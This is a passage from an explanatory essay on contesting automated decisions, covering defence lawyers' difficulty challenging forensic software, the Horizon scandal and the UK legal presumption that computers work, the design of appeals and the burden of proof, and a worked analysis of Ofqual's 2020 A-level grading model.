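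Some decisive facts are missing from the system's data. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a student accused of cheating who produces drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. If the detector looked only at the finished essay, its verdict may be the most reasonable one given the essay and still be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, taking extra evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real offices don't have an ideal model that includes handwritten notes, so somebody has to judge how much the notes should count. A human reviewer can do this even if she is worse than the system at ordinary cases, much as an official can justifiably override a system before it decides.

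The last kind of evidence is disagreement between equally accurate models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the office trains 100 models on the same past claims, varying only these choices, and all are about 92% accurate. For one woman's claim, 60 models output "refuse" and 40 output "pay." Whichever answer her data justify, at least 40 models are wrong. So if her data are correct, and the office had no good reason to choose one model over the others, it ran at least a 40% risk of choosing a model that would get her claim wrong. She probably couldn't tell this from a letter describing the system as 92% accurate.

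Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as a ground for reversing a decision, but it seems a better reason to review the decision carefully. The calculation uses the smaller of the two shares, here 40%, so it can never give a risk above 50%. A refusal that most of the models would also make may well be right. The case for reversal is stronger if the office's model refused her and most of the others would have paid. Agreement among the models doesn't show that a decision is right either, since all 100 would refuse the woman with the wrong payslip if they used the same wrong income.

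Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that both sides want a correct decision. They leave open what should happen when the decision-maker would rather win, as is usual in a criminal trial.

### Defence lawyers who could not test the software

Public defenders represent Americans who can't afford a lawyer. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 13 of them and four specialists who work with them about challenging software that helps convict their clients. The software included facial recognition, gunshot detectors, and programs that estimate whether a defendant's DNA is in a mixture from several people.

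Some lawyers didn't know there was anything to challenge. Several participants thought police were hiding their use of facial recognition, and one said officers would mention only that an eyewitness had identified the suspect. In DNA cases, the laboratory's report might give a result without naming the program that calculated it, and a lawyer who didn't recognise the wording wouldn't realise that a program had been used.

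Lawyers who did know about the software often found that the information they needed did not exist. One participant asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. Another said that police had to keep a screenshot of only the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results. A third had seen no test of a widely used gunshot detector in a big city, where tall buildings and traffic might make it less accurate. Participants also wanted to know how a DNA result would change under the defence's account of events, but laboratories often ran only the prosecution's version.

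Companies withheld other information as trade secrets. One participant described agreements that, read strictly, barred experts from telling the court about a fault they had found unless the company consented. Judges and jurors tended to trust the technology, and experts willing to testify for the defence were scarce and expensive. Many public defenders had little time to look for one. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost 75% of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended number of cases per lawyer.

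Several participants also said that prosecutors and companies withdrew the evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the software rigorously. That may be good for the defendant, but the software remains untested when it is used against someone else. The absence of successful challenges is also poor evidence that the software is reliable, because the challenges most likely to succeed may never reach a ruling.

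The interviews give only the defence's side, and Jin and Salehi warn that they may not represent public defenders across the country. A prosecutor might drop evidence to save time rather than to hide a fault. But a missing bug report is a problem for an appeal whatever the motive.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In England and Wales, the law made it harder for defendants to show that a computer was wrong. Faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, produced false evidence that money was missing from branches, and courts convicted the subpostmasters who ran those branches of crimes that had not happened. Dillon reports over 900 cases in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledges that courts wrongly convicted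 "hundreds" of subpostmasters.

The ministry also explains how the law on computer evidence changed. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could rely on a computer's record only after showing that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the accused can show that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the record must prove that the computer was working correctly.

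A subpostmaster had to find evidence of a fault before anybody had to prove that Horizon worked. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that this evidence is unlikely to be available to someone without access to the computer system. She knew she hadn't taken the money, but she couldn't inspect the software that contained the fault.

Computers usually work, but that isn't enough to justify the presumption. A company with 10,000 branches, whose software gets 99.9% of monthly branch accounts right, would produce 120,000 accounts a year and get 120 wrong. If each of those errors looks like missing money, and another 80 accounts show real thefts, the software is right about only 80 of the 200 shortfalls, or 40%. A court that starts from the software's general reliability is making the manager's mistake about appeals, because it uses the success rate for all cases to judge the disputed ones.

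A Ministry of Justice press release blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. The presumption that the software works could also be to blame. Prosecutors who can rely on it gain nothing by looking for faults, which they would have to do if they needed to prove that the software works.

The ministry worries that reform could slow down trials by requiring proof that every device works, since so many prosecutions now involve computers. In its call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, it suggested limiting the problem with rules that could cover results generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud detector's output, but leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the burden of proof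 on the prosecution and having three tiers of scrutiny for different types of system.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, moved an amendment to abolish the presumption, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Under the amendment, courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that every phone and camera worked. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that courts in France, Germany and India apply stricter rules and "have not ground to a halt".

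Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister. Arbuthnot had the impression that the government would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, and he said this would leave the presumption in place. UK Parliament now lists the bill as the Victims and Courts Act 2026. Rules that made prosecutors disclose known faults early could still help defendants. But Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how people could prove their case without proper access to the system, and a rule that only lets them object would not give them that access.

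The cost of correcting these convictions shows why it is better to catch errors early. Lord Beamish told the House that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position on Horizon, according to Parallel Parliament. The Post Office was also opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. The convicted woman had already died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

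The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefits fraud, with support from the Post Office, according to *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026). In July 2026 the department was still facing criticism for how slowly it was reviewing these cases.

### Who should review the decision

An office that wants a working appeals process has to choose a reviewer, and the cheapest is another caseworker in the same building, who knows the rules but may not want to embarrass her manager. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends an impartial second review with published time limits and access for reviewers. Access matters as much as impartiality, because an independent tribunal that receives only the office's letter has no better chance of finding a software fault than a subpostmaster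 had.

The reviewer could also be a second system. If it is 92% accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first system's, it corrects about 55 of the 60 wrongful refusals and adds 8 wrongful payments. That leaves about 33 mistakes, compared with 44 for the human reviewer. A second system that makes the same mistakes as the first would help much less, so the office should check for this overlap. It should also choose a system that can consider what the claimant says on appeal.

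Claimants also need to be able to reach the reviewer. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey of 519 social media users about the platforms' decisions on their content. Some platforms had no review process. Many of the 230 people who appealed had trouble with the process, and complained that they got no instructions or never heard back. If problems like these keep half of the wrongly refused claimants from reaching the benefits office's reviewer, she can correct at most 30 of the 60 mistakes.

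### Whether the reviewer sees the system's verdict first

A reviewer who sees the system's conclusion first may give it too much weight. In the Dane County bail trial, judges agreed with the risk score's recommendation somewhat more often when they had seen it. If the office's reviewer adopts the refusal in half of the appeals and judges the other half with her usual 85% accuracy, she corrects 25.5 mistakes and adds 7.5. That leaves 62 mistakes, compared with 44 if she judges every appeal herself.

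The verdict is hard to hide completely, since everyone knows that the people who appeal have lost. The office could mix in some paid claims, which would also let it find some wrongful payments. Yet the reviewer eventually needs the system's data and reasons to discover errors such as a misread date. She could sensibly read the claimant's evidence first, write down a provisional answer, and only then look at how the system reached its own. If she changes her mind, she should have to name the fact or rule that changed it. This procedure is an inference from how people use advice, and an office should test it by giving some reviewers the verdict first and others last.

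### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a refusal stands unless the claimant proves it wrong, and 25 of the 60 wrongly refused people can do so. That leaves 55 of the office's 80 mistakes uncorrected. Now suppose a refusal is overturned unless the office can show which fact and which rule justify it. The office might manage this for 90 of the 100 correct refusals and, because some records are convincing but mistaken, for 10 of the 60 wrongful ones. This would correct 50 mistakes and add 10, leaving 40.

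The second rule works well only if the office keeps good records. If its records supported only 60 of the 100 correct refusals, the office would have to pay the other 40 people, who don't qualify, and 70 mistakes would remain. This gives the office a strong reason to keep better records. Aler Tubella and colleagues recommend storing the data behind each decision and the version of the software that made it, because a system that keeps learning may decide the same claim differently a month later.

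Under a fair division of the burden of proof, each side would prove what it is in a position to know. The claimant can explain who sleeps in her flat and produce the right payslip. The office can show what data the system used, which rule it applied and what faults the vendor knows about. The office should not require the claimant to locate a fault in the system before it will look for one.

### Whether a successful appeal corrects the system

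Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on AI ethics, and found a general view that contesting an algorithm's decision requires the same processes as contesting a person's. Many of the organisations whose views they studied were likely to run appeals themselves. Using the same processes is a good starting point, but a fault in a system can affect far more claims than one caseworker's mistake. Abiri recommends remedies that correct the rules as well as the individual outcomes.

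Suppose 20 of the 60 wrongful refusals come from one fault in reading dates, and only five of those 20 people appeal. If the office only pays the five, the other 15 never get their money, and the fault produces another 20 wrongful refusals in the next 1,000 claims. If it finds the fault, it can repair the software and rerun the old claims, including those of people who never appealed. An office that settles strong appeals to avoid an investigation loses the chance to find such faults, as courts do when a prosecutor withdraws software evidence before anyone can examine it.

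The office shouldn't simply retrain its system on the results of appeals. In the first example the reviewer allows 66 appeals, and she is wrong about 15 of them (23%). Appeals also never reveal the 20 people whom the system wrongly paid, so a system trained on appeals alone would probably approve too many claims. Before changing the software, someone should find out why the system got a claim wrong and check whether the same cause affected other people's claims.

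## A full assessment of one case: England's 2020 exam grades

England's A-level results in 2020 raise all of these questions. A-levels are the exams that most English pupils applying to university take at 18, usually in three subjects, with grades from A* down to E. The government cancelled the exams in March because of the pandemic. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, asked teachers to estimate their pupils' grades and then used a statistical model to standardise the results. It argued that this would be fairer and more consistent than using the teachers' grades alone. Pupils received their grades on 13 August, and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August.

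### How the model set a grade

For each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a rank order of the pupils. Ofqual wanted rankings because people tend to be better at comparing pupils with one another than at judging them against an abstract standard. Except in small classes, the model ignored the teachers' grades and used only the ranking. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a 319-page technical report published on results day, describes the procedure:

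1. Take the school's results in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Use national figures to estimate how those past pupils should have done, given their results in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. Do the same for this year's pupils.
3. Add the difference between the two estimates to the school's past results. This gives the share of this year's class that should get each grade.
4. Give out the grades in rank order.
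5. Adjust the grade boundaries nationally, so that results across the country are close to what pupils' GCSEs predict.

Step 3 uses the formula *P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*). For any grade, *c* is the share of past pupils who got that grade or better, *p* is the share predicted from their GCSEs, and *q* is the share predicted for this year's pupils. The factor *r* reduces the adjustment if some pupils have no GCSE record.

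Suppose a school entered 60 pupils for a subject over the previous three years, and none got an A*. This year it enters 20. The teachers rank Leah first and expect her to get an A*. Her GCSE results are in the top tenth nationally. The past pupils' GCSE results were spread evenly from the third tenth to the seventh, and those of Leah's 19 classmates are similar on average. The class is invented, but the chances of each grade come from an example in Ofqual's report, in which 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth got an A*.

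| Grade or better | Past results (*c*) | Predicted for past pupils (*p*) | Predicted for this year's pupils (*q*) | Result of the formula (*P*) | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 5% | 9.5% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 2 |
| B | 25% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% | 6 |
| C | 65% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 67.0% | 13 |
| D | 90% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 90.7% | 18 |

The last two pupils get an E. Leah gets an A because the formula gives 1.8% for A*, which is about a third of a pupil in a class of 20 and rounds to zero. The figure would have to be at least 2.5%, or half a pupil, for anyone in the class to get an A*. Leah's GCSEs are already in the model's highest category, so better ones would not have helped. But if one of the 60 past pupils had got an A*, the figure would have been 3.4% and Leah would have got an A* too.

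The national adjustment in step 5 could still have raised her grade. The model's scale has 100 marks for each grade. An A* starts at 600, and Leah is just under 590, so she would get her A* if the national boundary fell by a little more than ten marks.

If the teachers had proposed one A*, two As, five Bs, seven Cs and five Ds, the model would have lowered eight of the 20 grades.

Past results are a poor guide for small classes, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight there. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total past entry, which is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*) for two numbers *a* and *b*. If this was below 5, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the model, and in between it blended the two. For a school with the same number of pupils every year, the harmonic mean is 1.5 times the class size. Such a school's pupils therefore received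 their teachers' grades in classes of three or fewer, and those grades had no weight in classes of ten or more.

### How accurate the model was

Ofqual tested 11 models by having them predict the 2019 results from earlier years' data, then counting how often the predicted grade was exactly the one the pupil had achieved. This was a sensible test, because the models couldn't use the results they were trying to predict. The Ofqual report gives these figures for the chosen model:

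| A-level subject | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| English language | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Biology | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| Physics | 58.5% | 95.5% |
| Law | 55.5% | 95.6% |
| Latin | 52.6% | 91.5% |
| Electronics | 51.9% | 94.4% |

The test left out the special treatment of small classes, so it may understate the model's accuracy in subjects such as Latin. Even so, about four in ten mathematics grades were wrong. Universities usually make offers based on three grades. If each grade had a 60% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, about 22% of pupils would receive three correct grades.

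Ofqual's summary emphasised accuracy to within one grade, which exceeded 90% in 51 of 55 subjects once Ofqual excluded schools with fewer than ten entries. This suggests that large errors were uncommon, but a pupil who needs a B to study nursing can lose her place if she is wrongly given a C.

A better defence is that ordinary exams are also unreliable. Ofqual compared the model's accuracy with the chance that normal marking produces the grade a senior examiner would have given, and found a similar range across subjects. Some of the model's apparent mistakes in the test may therefore have been mistakes in the 2019 marking. But the two figures measure different things, because examiners who disagree about an essay have read it, while the model produced grades without using any of the pupil's work.

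The test also gave the model an advantage it didn't have in 2020. Teachers had not ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. The report acknowledges that its accuracy figures assume correct rankings. In the studies it cites, teachers' estimates correlated with pupils' results at 0.76 to 0.85, which is good but well short of perfect. The model was therefore probably less accurate in 2020 than in the test, though nobody knows by how much.

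This matters for premise 1, the claim that the system is more accurate than the people it replaces. According to the research Ofqual reviewed, about half of teachers' estimates are exactly right, a third are too high and a sixth are too low. The model was more accurate than that in every subject in the table, but only after it had been given the pupils' true order from the exam itself. Ofqual never compared the model with teachers on equal terms, and said it lacked the data to test methods that relied more on teachers' grades.

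Ofqual did not choose this model for its accuracy alone. A variant that relied less on past results when a school had few pupils was more accurate in all eight subjects Ofqual used to compare the models, by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Ofqual rejected it mainly because its errors were more closely related to the social make-up of schools, which is a respectable reason to accept a small loss of accuracy.

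### What counted as the right grade

Ofqual's first aim was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved if they had taken their exams. No later event could show whether it had succeeded. Ofqual offered exams in the autumn, but a pupil's result after months away from school wouldn't show what she would have got in June. Ofqual wrote "We will never know" about pupils who thought they would have done better in an exam.

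The second standard was that national results should resemble those of previous years. This was easy to check, but a model can meet it while giving many pupils the wrong grade, because swapping two pupils' grades doesn't change the national results.

The two standards can conflict even if teachers make no mistakes. Suppose ten pupils each have a 70% chance of a B and a 30% chance of a C. A teacher asked for each pupil's most likely grade should write ten Bs. About seven would be right, but the class would have three more Bs than an exam would probably have produced. A model that corrects the total has to give three pupils a C. If the ranking perfectly matches how the pupils would have done in the exam, all ten grades are right. If the ranking is no better than chance, the expected number of correct grades falls from 7 to 5.8 (7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3). Ofqual's test used a perfect ranking, so it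 couldn't reveal this loss.

Something like this probably explains part of the teachers' generosity. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. They knew every year some pupils have a bad day, but they couldn't have known which ones would.

### Whose grades the model lowered

About 281,000 of 718,276 final A-level grades (39.1%) were lower than the teachers' grades, and 2.2% were higher. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. Ofqual reported that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teachers' grade or within one grade of it, which measures agreement with the teachers rather than accuracy.

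The share of grades at A or above rose at every kind of school, but by very different amounts. At private schools it went from 43.9% in 2019 to 48.6%, an increase of 4.7 percentage points. At comprehensives it rose by 2 points to 21.8%, and at sixth-form and further education colleges by only 0.3 points to 20.8%.

The exception for small classes is probably much of the reason. Private schools tend to have smaller classes and to enter more pupils for subjects that few people take. In Latin, 72.4% of schools had so few pupils that their teachers' grades stood, compared with 8.3% in psychology. Among pupils with GCSE records, the share getting at least an A was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin and 0.5 percentage points above it in psychology. In its report, Ofqual took this kind of difference as a sign that its method was working as intended.

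No model can reliably predict the results of three pupils from those of the nine before them, so very small classes kept their teachers' grades. Ofqual could still have kept national results steady by marking larger classes down further, but decided that this would be unfair to them. But if a pupil in a Latin class of three and another in a psychology class of 25 both had teachers who were one grade too generous, only the Latin pupil was sure to keep the extra grade.

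Ofqual found no evidence that the process was biased against poorer pupils. Among those eligible for free school meals, the share of grades at A or above was 18.0%, against 18.1% in 2019, while for other pupils it rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. The gap widened by one percentage point on this measure, but it was close to the gap in 2018, and the poorer pupils' GCSE results were slightly weaker than the year before. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, accepts that attainment gaps did not widen, but identifies the perception that the model disadvantaged poorer pupils as a key cause of the public's anger.

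A model can keep the averages for large groups steady and still be unfair to individuals. Leah's A* would hardly change the average for pupils on free school meals, but it might decide whether she becomes a doctor. The model also made no allowance for schools that were improving. Ofqual had evidence for this choice, since only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016, but pupils at those schools could still get grades that were too low.

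### What a pupil could learn and challenge

Ofqual could have accurately explained to Leah that her teachers ranked her first, but the formula gave her class 1.8% at A* when it needed 2.5% for her to get one. The procedure used only two facts about her, her rank and her GCSEs, and neither held her back. She missed an A* because none of 60 other people had got one. To check the result, she would have needed other people's data, as would the Houston teachers, whose scores depended on other teachers' pupils.

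Leah's teachers could have given her a much better case reason for their own grade. In Ofqual's survey of teaching staff, mock exams were by far the strongest source of evidence, followed by class tests and classwork. A teacher could have pointed to Leah's mock paper, and Leah could have disputed its marking. But Ofqual had told schools not to disclose their grades or rankings to pupils or parents while preparing them, so that nobody could pressure the teachers.

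A pupil who thought her grade was wrong couldn't appeal to the exam board herself. Her school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong information, or if the board had used the wrong data or misapplied the procedure. Ofqual later also let schools appeal if they could show that their past results were a poor guide to their 2020 pupils. Pupils couldn't appeal against their teachers' judgment of their grade or rank.

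Appeals on these grounds would have caught a typing error, but most of the model's mistakes were probably not of that kind. In the tests, it got 39% of mathematics grades wrong even with the right data and the right procedure. Leah's best hope was to appeal on the added ground, but her school would have had to make the case for her. A reviewer who could read students' mock papers might well have judged cases like Leah's more accurately than the model did.

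The Office for Statistics Regulation found that little human review of individual grades took place before results day, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. It thought the regulators could have foreseen concern about grades far below teachers' predictions and should have examined such cases beforehand. An official could easily have found them by listing the 25,000 results that were two or more grades below the teachers' predictions and starting with pupils who had strong GCSEs and a high rank.

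Two days before the results, ministers tried to widen the grounds for appeal by promising that pupils could use mock exam results to challenge their grades. Ofqual published criteria for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Universities were already filling their places, so even a successful appeal could have come too late to secure one.

### Who had the authority to choose the method

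Ofqual's legal position was much stronger than its claim to accuracy. Parliament had created it to regulate qualifications, and on 31 March 2020 the Education Secretary formally directed it to standardise grades across schools and keep their distribution similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* then required the exam boards to use the method. No private vendor chose the settings, and Parliament could question the people responsible.

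Ofqual also consulted the public. Of those who responded, 89% supported its aims, and 54% agreed that it should put more weight on statistics than on teachers' grades. The respondents had chosen to take part, so these figures don't reliably measure support among the wider public, and someone who agreed with the principle in spring might still reject the grade it produced in August. The Office for Statistics Regulation noted that where regulators across the UK tested public acceptability, they asked mainly about the process rather than its effect on individuals.

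The minister's direction settled how much worse it is to give a pupil too low a grade than too high a one, which no accuracy test could determine. Ofqual recognised in its report that giving many pupils low grades "would have far more significant consequences", since the purpose of the results was to let them move on. That was a reason to be generous, but the minister had directed Ofqual to keep results in line with earlier years. Ofqual mostly did so, while giving pupils the benefit of the doubt on smaller points. An elected minister can properly make this choice, but the authority to choose a method doesn't make its results correct, and Ofqual still owed Leah a way to challenge hers.

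### The reversal and its cost

Ofqual decided that pupils would receive their teachers' grade unless the model's grade was higher. In its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021*, Ofqual accepts that its approach "did not command public confidence" and records that its chair, Roger Taylor, apologised publicly. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had used different models, also went back to teachers' grades.

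Ofqual had predicted the effect on results. The teachers' grades gave 13.9% of entries an A*, compared with 7.7% in 2019, and 37.7% at least an A, compared with 25.2%. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that pupils kept the higher of their two grades, so the final share at A or above can't have been lower than 37.7%. Between 2018 and 2019, that share had changed by about one percentage point. In 2021 the Education Secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", and the share rose above 44%. By 2023, after exams had returned, it was back near its 2019 level.

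The inflation was unfair to some people. A pupil with three Bs from 2019 who applied to university a year later had to compete with pupils whose teachers had given them the benefit of the doubt. Within the 2020 group, pupils with strict teachers lost out to pupils with generous ones, which Ofqual had designed the model to prevent. Leah got her A*, but a pupil of equal ability at another school might have kept an A because her teachers had followed the instructions more strictly.

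Ofqual was right that the teachers' grades needed some correction. But the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one it acted on, because a large school's past results are a good guide to how many high grades it is likely to get and a much weaker guide to which pupils should get them. Ofqual could have used the model to find schools whose grades looked implausible and asked them for evidence, such as mock papers. It is unclear whether the exam boards could have done this for thousands of schools in two months during a lockdown.

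The Royal Statistical Society had asked for an inquiry after what its *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models* (2021) calls "significant inconsistencies" in the results. Sharon Witherspoon, one of its vice-presidents, said a lack of transparency had distressed thousands of students, according to AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020).

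The resulting review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, published in March 2021, found that the teams behind all four UK models had acted with honesty and integrity on a very difficult task. It also found that they had not fully communicated the models' uncertainty and that too few outside experts had examined the methods. Its main conclusion is that public confidence depends on openness and public acceptability as well as technical design. That is true, but better communication would not have removed Leah's complaint. If Ofqual had explained the model perfectly in June, she would still have been unlikely to get an A* whatever she could do, and would only have known it two months earlier.

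Under a policy published in April 2024, Ofqual does not allow exam boards to use AI as the only marker of a pupil's work, partly because its rules call for human judgment. It does think AI might help check the quality of human marking. An AI marker would avoid the worst feature of the 2020 model because it would base the mark on what the pupil had written. An exam board could test it against senior examiners on the same scripts, and a pupil who disagreed with her mark could ask for a person to re-mark her answer.
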